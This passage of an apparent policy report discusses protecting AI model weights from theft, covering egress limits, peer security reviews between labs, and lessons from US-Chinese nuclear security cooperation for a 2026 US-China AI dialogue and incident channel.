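Suppose the lab has promised that nobody can copy the smallest useful version of its model, 525 gigabytes, over the network in less than 60 days. Then no more than 525 ÷ 60 = 8.75 gigabytes may leave in a day. If the reviewers get 40 gigabytes out in 24 hours, copying the whole file at that rate would take about 13 days, and the lab has not kept its promise. The reviewers would also note how long the staff took to notice the copying and whether they closed the route or only that connection.

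Catching a few test attacks is weak evidence that a lab's monitoring works. Monitoring that misses one attack in five would still catch five out of five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The monitoring would have to catch 14 in a row before the reviewers could be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in five. No lab will want to run 14 full exercises in one visit, but it can run automated attacks all year and let the reviewers inspect the results.

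### Findings worth stealing

A list of a lab's weaknesses would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and a reviewer who has visited several labs would be an obvious person to bribe or threaten. The IAEA's rules on notes and copies help protect written information, but reviewers will still remember what they saw. They therefore need the same vetting as the lab's own administrators, and those who review defences against states may also need government clearance.

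It also helps to divide knowledge among the reviewers. Under the IAEA's guidelines, a host treats all members of a team as equally trustworthy, so it presumably shows the team only what it would show the least trusted member. A lab could instead let one reviewer see the network and another the hardware, and let only the team leader see everything. Reviewers should tell the lab about a serious flaw on the day they find it, and the lab should fix it before anyone writes a summary.

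The neutral body should not keep an archive of the reports. The IAEA keeps a copy of every mission report, but an archive of eight labs' unrepaired flaws would be an excellent target for hackers. If the body keeps only a checksum of each report, the lab can't alter its copy undetected before the return visit, and a thief who breaks into the body's computers learns very little. The lab could still lose the report, so the summary has to list how many findings were urgent and when the lab promised to fix them.

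Some risk remains, and whether it is worth taking depends on what the lab would otherwise miss. If a visiting engineer can find a weakness in two weeks, a state with years to look would probably find it too, and the lab can repair it only if somebody points it out.

### Rivals, trade secrets and competition law

Engineers from a rival lab might learn how many chips the host has, how it runs its models cheaply or what it plans to release, so the body should borrow security staff rather than researchers. The reviewers don't need to see training methods and could test a dummy model. The data centre's layout would still reveal some secrets, so a lab may prefer to have only the body's own employees review its newest sites. Because of the Californian rule mentioned earlier, the body generally can't stop former reviewers from joining a competitor.

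Competition law limits how labs can cooperate on security, but the limits are manageable. The law is aimed at rivals who act together to fix prices, divide up customers or hold back products. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise such concerns. Labs can stay close to that guidance by sharing only information about attacks and defences, and leaving out prices, customers and release dates. A rule that no member may release a model until the others have approved its security would be much riskier, so labs that want one should ask the government to make it.

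The body can share lessons from a review with the other labs without naming the host. Nilsson and colleagues noted in 2016 that there was no way to share IPPAS results like this. The IAEA has since built a database of more than 500 good practices, open only to official contacts in each country. It records what hosts do well, and each host has to agree before its practice is added. Labs would benefit more from hearing what went wrong, such as that temporary copies made during maintenance were missing from a register. With only eight labs, the others might guess which one had the problem, so the body should wait until the host has fixed it before sharing the lesson. The exception is a flaw in a shared chip or cloud service that leaves the other labs exposed as well.

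### Signs that a review has become a formality

A voluntary review can easily become a way for the host to collect praise. The host chooses the site and the subjects, the reviewers are polite colleagues who may want the host to visit them in turn, and the public sees a press release. The IAEA accepts this risk in its International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) because many states would not otherwise admit reviewers. Labs can reduce the risk by letting reviewers choose some of the sites and by agreeing to a follow-up visit before they know the findings.

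The number of recommendations is a poor guide to whether a review works. Bayer calls comparisons of this number between states "rather meaningless", because it depends on how much the team looked at and how open the host was. A lab that hides its problems will get a short list. Whether the lab fixes the urgent findings is a better guide. If the reviewers find the same serious weakness on the return visit and again the following year, the lab is not acting on their advice. If it closes every minor recommendation and leaves the expensive ones open, its published completion rate will look good while the weights remain easy to steal.

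Other signs show up in the review itself. The lab may exclude its newest data centre every year, saying it isn't finished, or refuse every reviewer known to be strict. If test attacks never succeed, the defences may be excellent, but somebody may also have warned the staff, or the reviewers may have tried only familiar methods. A second team that hasn't seen the first team's plan can find out which explanation is right.

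A real intrusion is the hardest test of the reviews, so when one is discovered, the neutral body should compare the intruder's route with its earlier reports. If the reviewers had warned about the route, the lab failed to act on the warning. If they had examined and approved it, their methods need to change, and every other lab that passed the same check should be tested again. If intruders at several labs used routes outside the agreed scope, the members have been reviewing the wrong things.

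## Sharing protective methods with a rival state

Competing labs can review one another's security because they usually fear theft by someone else more than theft by each other. Sharing is harder for two governments that suspect each other of stealing weights. A government that teaches its rival how to protect weights may shut out its own spies, and may also help the rival's spies get in if it reveals its own defences. The United States has faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. It helped the Soviet Union and later Russia protect theirs, but withheld such help from China and Pakistan.

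### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a lock that blocks a nuclear weapon's arming or firing circuit until someone enters the right code, so neither a guard nor a thief can set the weapon off alone. American engineers developed the first ones around 1960, when the United States kept many weapons in Europe, some on allied aircraft with few American guards.

Later versions also limit the number of guesses. Suppose a lock has a six-digit code and disables the weapon after ten wrong attempts. Someone who guesses at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it.

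A lock on a nuclear weapon doesn't make the weapon more powerful, and the United States was safer if no Soviet officer could fire a missile on his own authority. The closest equivalent for weights is encryption, but a lab has to decrypt its weights whenever it runs the model, while a nuclear weapon can stay locked until it is used.

### Ding's theory and his four cases

In his 2024 article *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a government willing to help a rival may still fail if the technology is complex. It can share a simple technology, such as a coded switch, at a distance, because the rival's engineers can build their own once they know that it is possible and useful. Complex technologies require know-how that nobody can fully write down, so engineers from both countries have to work together. They may also have to discuss the weapons themselves,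 because the more advanced locks are built deep inside the weapons. Neither side will do that unless earlier, less sensitive work has built trust.

Ding tests the theory on four cases:

| Country | Period | What the United States did | How the theory explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961 to 1963 | Shared the idea of the early locks | The locks were simple enough to describe |
| China | 1990 to 1999 | Withheld help | The technology had become complex, and the two sides lacked the necessary trust |
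| Pakistan | 1998 to 2003 | Withheld help | The same |
| Russia | 1994 to 2007 | Helped with the safety and security of warheads | Scientists at the weapons laboratories had already worked together |

A state can share a simple technology by describing it publicly. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech, and the Kennedy administration wanted Moscow to hear about them. The United States did not have to hand over drawings or let Soviet engineers into its laboratories.

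Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that extremists might seize one. They still did not share the locks that prevent unauthorized use of American weapons. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), the officials feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could increase the overall risk. Pakistani officials suspected that American locks would contain a hidden way to disable the weapons. The United States did supply simpler equipment, such as fences and detectors, which Pakistan could install without showing anyone a warhead.

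Four cases are too few to separate the effect of complexity from the other differences between the countries. Russia's weapons institutes, for example, were desperately short of money in the 1990s, which gave them a strong reason to let Americans in. RAND concludes that experts should get to know each other early, because a lack of earlier contact impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan. This explanation is too simple for China, whose weapons scientists had been exchanging visits with Americans for years.

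### How US-Chinese cooperation grew and collapsed

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) gives the fullest account of these visits. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and later tried to revive the cooperation, so he has a stake in how it is judged, but he describes its failures in detail.

In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The US Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. But the treaty's ban on helping others make nuclear weapons applies only to states that have none, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted. By 1994 Hecker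 and his colleagues believed that China might have got help with the locks from Russia instead.

Civilian cooperation went better. Starting in 1984, American laboratories trained Chinese specialists to measure and account for nuclear material. By July 1994, five Chinese scientists had completed long stays there. They laid the foundations of China's safeguards system and introduced accounting at its two nuclear power plants.

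American and Chinese weapons laboratories were also in contact. Five scientists from China's weapons programme visited Los Alamos in June 1988, including Yu Min, known as the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb. Two years later, five Americans toured Lop Nur. Their hosts knew that only two were full-fledged weapons scientists; the other three had links to intelligence analysis. In October 1994 Hecker took four colleagues to the academy in Mianyang that designs China's warheads. That week, without his knowledge, the academy tested a more advanced type of warhead at Lop Nur.

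Hecker wanted to start with basic science, build trust and then move on to weapons safety, but the State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and safeguards, and officials from six agencies supervised it. The weapons scientists lost much of the contact they had built up. Even under these limits, the two countries held a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 to show Chinese officials how to combine physical protection, control and accounting in a single system.

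The contacts between the American and Chinese laboratories ended within a year. A committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, concluded in January 1999 that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by spying, but thought it more likely that China had used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The contacts stopped even though the panel pointed out that they might be valuable for safety and nonproliferation. Hecker notes that nobody has proved the sensational accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos.

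When he tried to restart the work in 2004, a Chinese general asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials would accept "legal" but not "beneficial", and the weapons laboratories never resumed their programme. Civilian cooperation did recover. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, for example, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material.

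### The training centre and the unofficial talks

The largest joint project began in January 2011, when presidents Obama and Hu agreed to build a nuclear security training centre near Beijing. It opened in 2016. According to Thorpe, a fellow at NTI, the centre teaches people from across the Asia-Pacific to test security equipment, detect intruders, respond to attacks and stop smuggling. He thinks a similar project would be extremely difficult today.

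NTI (2026) reports that competition between the two countries has "derailed" their official work on nuclear security. Experts still meet unofficially. Stanford University ran a programme with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes the programme as building on long relationships between scientists. NTI and two Chinese organisations have held a separate dialogue since 2018. Its participants met at the training centre on 28 and 29 July 2026 to discuss AI in nuclear security, new kinds of reactor and the 2027 review of the amended convention. Thorpe reports that they agreed people must remain involved in every decision nuclear facilities make with AI.

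It is hard to say how much safer this cooperation made nuclear material. The Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* credits both joint work and each country's own efforts for improvements in the United States, Russia and China. Hecker saw lax or non-existent security at a civilian institute in Beijing in 1994 and dramatic improvement over some 40 later visits to China. He doesn't know how much of that improvement reached the weapons complex, because the Americans had lost their contacts there.

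The record supports part of Ding's theory. China received methods for guarding and accounting for civilian material, but no help with weapons. Trust between scientists, however, could not protect the cooperation from a spying scandal. Cooperation on model weights would be even more vulnerable to such a scandal, because the two governments would be discussing how to guard what each suspects the other of trying to steal. They should therefore start with methods that remain useful if contact ends.

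### What sharing each measure gives away

Helping a rival to protect weights can do harm in three ways. The rival may learn something that improves its models or chips, it may learn how to attack the helper's labs, and the contact may give its spies a chance to recruit someone. The risk varies greatly from one measure to another:

| Measure | What the rival learns | What to share |
|---|---|---|
| General standards and staff vetting | Very little, since much of it is already public | Everything, through publications and courses |
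| Incident warnings | That something went wrong, and how quickly the victim noticed | What others need to protect themselves |
| Secure hardware | Engineering that may also help it make better chips | The requirements, but not the designs |
| A lab's own defences | Where to attack | Nothing |

A government can share general standards, as McNaughton shared the idea of the locks. The draft SL5 Standard, for instance, is public, so a Chinese lab can adopt the two-person approval it describes. A course on screening administrators or responding to an intruder would also reveal little, and the centre near Beijing already teaches similar subjects for nuclear sites. The courses should use invented data centres as examples.

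RAND suggests that the United States could learn from China about incident reporting because, as of early 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of it. More broadly, it advises that avoiding technical cooperation may be safer, since methods that make AI safer often make it more capable too. For example, a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also be used to train it to help with them, and research into how models work internally has sometimes inspired more efficient designs.

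This objection is weaker for most ways of protecting weights. An egress limit or a rule that two people must approve a transfer doesn't improve the model. Secure accelerators are the main exception, because learning to encrypt a chip's memory without slowing the chip down also teaches a company something about making good chips. The United States is unlikely to share such designs while it restricts the chips themselves. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Washington tightened its chip restrictions again in November 2026, and Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get with a licence.

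American experts could still list the protections that a secure chip needs, and Chinese companies would design their own chips. The companies might prefer this anyway, because they might distrust American chips as Pakistan distrusted American locks. Security software is easier to share than hardware if its developers publish the source code, because the recipient can check it for hidden access before using it.

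Ding's distinction also shows where sharing between rivals is likely to stop. Many SL3 measures against criminals are simple enough to explain in a document. Engineers would have to examine a real site to give useful advice on protecting against top-priority state operations. Close allies might do this together, but the United States and China won't.

### The dilemma of helping a rival

The argument for helping is that criminals and terrorists will steal from whichever lab is easiest to rob. Suppose they have a 2 per cent chance each year of stealing a dangerous model from an American lab and a 20 per cent chance of stealing an equally dangerous one from a Chinese lab. If the two chances are independent, the chance that they get at least one model is

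1 − (0.98 × 0.80) = 21.6 per cent

If the American lab halves its own risk, the total falls only to 20.8 per cent, whereas it falls to 11.8 per cent if the Chinese lab does the same. These figures are invented, but when the rival's lab is a much easier target, improving its security does more good than further improving one's own.

Helping a rival protect its model weights has no benefit if the rival publishes them, as several leading Chinese developers do. It becomes valuable when those developers keep a dangerous model private, or when a Chinese agency holds a stolen copy of an American model.

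However, better security also keeps out the spies of the country that shared the methods. American intelligence agencies presumably want to know what Chinese models can do and whether China's military is using them. If they lose that access, a dangerous programme could advance unnoticed. Friendly contact can't be relied on to reveal everything, since Hecker toured the academy at Mianyang without learning that it was testing a warhead.

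Some protective measures hinder spies more than others. A ten-page report on a model's abilities might take up 50 kilobytes, while the weights in the earlier example take up 1.05 terabytes. With an egress limit of 1 megabit per second, sending out the report takes less than half a second and sending out the weights takes 97 days. The limit therefore prevents theft of the weights but barely affects spies who are looking for information. Strict vetting and narrow access to documents affect them much more. A government that wants to help a rival protect its weights without losing its own intelligence on that rival could begin with egress limits and encrypted storage.

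The country with the better models also gives up less by sharing protective methods. If American labs are ahead, American spies have little reason to copy Chinese weights and mainly want information about them. Chinese spies would lose more if American labs improved their security, but those labs need to do that whether or not Washington shares its methods.

Protection may also make a rival bolder. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes that could let Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". A government that trusts its lab's security might build a model it would otherwise consider too dangerous to keep. This risk is weaker for weight security than for methods that make a model more reliable, because protecting the weights doesn't make the model more suitable for military use.

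### Secrecy and racing

Tighter security could also make an AI race worse, because each government would see less of the other's work and might assume the other was ahead. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had only a handful, but by then the fear had helped to speed up American missile programmes. Similarly, a lab that can't see its rival's progress may fear it is behind and cut its safety tests short.

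The opposite argument is that poor security discourages safety testing. A lab that expects spies to copy its model within weeks gains little by delaying the next model for safety tests, because the thief can continue development from the stolen copy. A lab with secure weights and a six-month lead can spend three months on tests and still be ahead.

A leading lab that is able to slow down may still not do so, because it may use its lead to win customers or fear a rival that it can no longer see. Distillation and published research would also reduce its lead during a pause. Good security means the leader loses less by pausing, but it doesn't give the lab that is behind room to pause.

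The two arguments are about different kinds of secrecy. A slowdown requires a lab to keep others from copying its weights, while the fear that drives a race comes from not knowing what the rival can do. Governments could guard the weights strictly and still tell each other which dangerous abilities they have found in testing, how large their next training runs will be and what safeguards they use. They would have reason to doubt some of these statements, but large data centres are hard to hide, so each side could compare the other's claims with the computing power it can see.

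If governments classify test results along with the weights, the warning about racing becomes much stronger. A security agreement between rivals should therefore specify what stays open as well as what its members must secure.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to a Greek news article (InfoCom, 2026, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*), the announcement gave no date for opening the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

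In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, several experts tried to fill in these gaps. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. He added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

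On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries had begun the dialogue and were setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This exchange would cover testing methods, but not necessarily test results.

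Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi wanted the two countries to work together to prevent AI security risks, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But Trump told the leaders at the same summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). AsiaOne reports that the two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

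So far the two governments have publicly promised to talk and to warn each other, but they have not described any joint measure for protecting weights. The warning channel could still help after a theft. Chan expects it to cover only incidents that have already caused serious harm, in which case a warning about stolen weights would come too late. The governments could agree to also warn each other when they confirm that a third party has stolen a model above an agreed capability tier. The warning would describe the danger but not how the thief got in, unless the same flaw put the other country's labs at risk.

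The channel is much less suitable when the victim suspects the government at the other end. By sending a warning, the victim would reveal to the thief that it has noticed the theft, perhaps before it has found every way in. The victim would do better to remove the intruder first and then decide whether to accuse anyone. Both governments could agree in advance not to treat a warning as an accusation or silence as proof of anything, so that either can report a theft by criminals without having to discuss its suspicions about the other.
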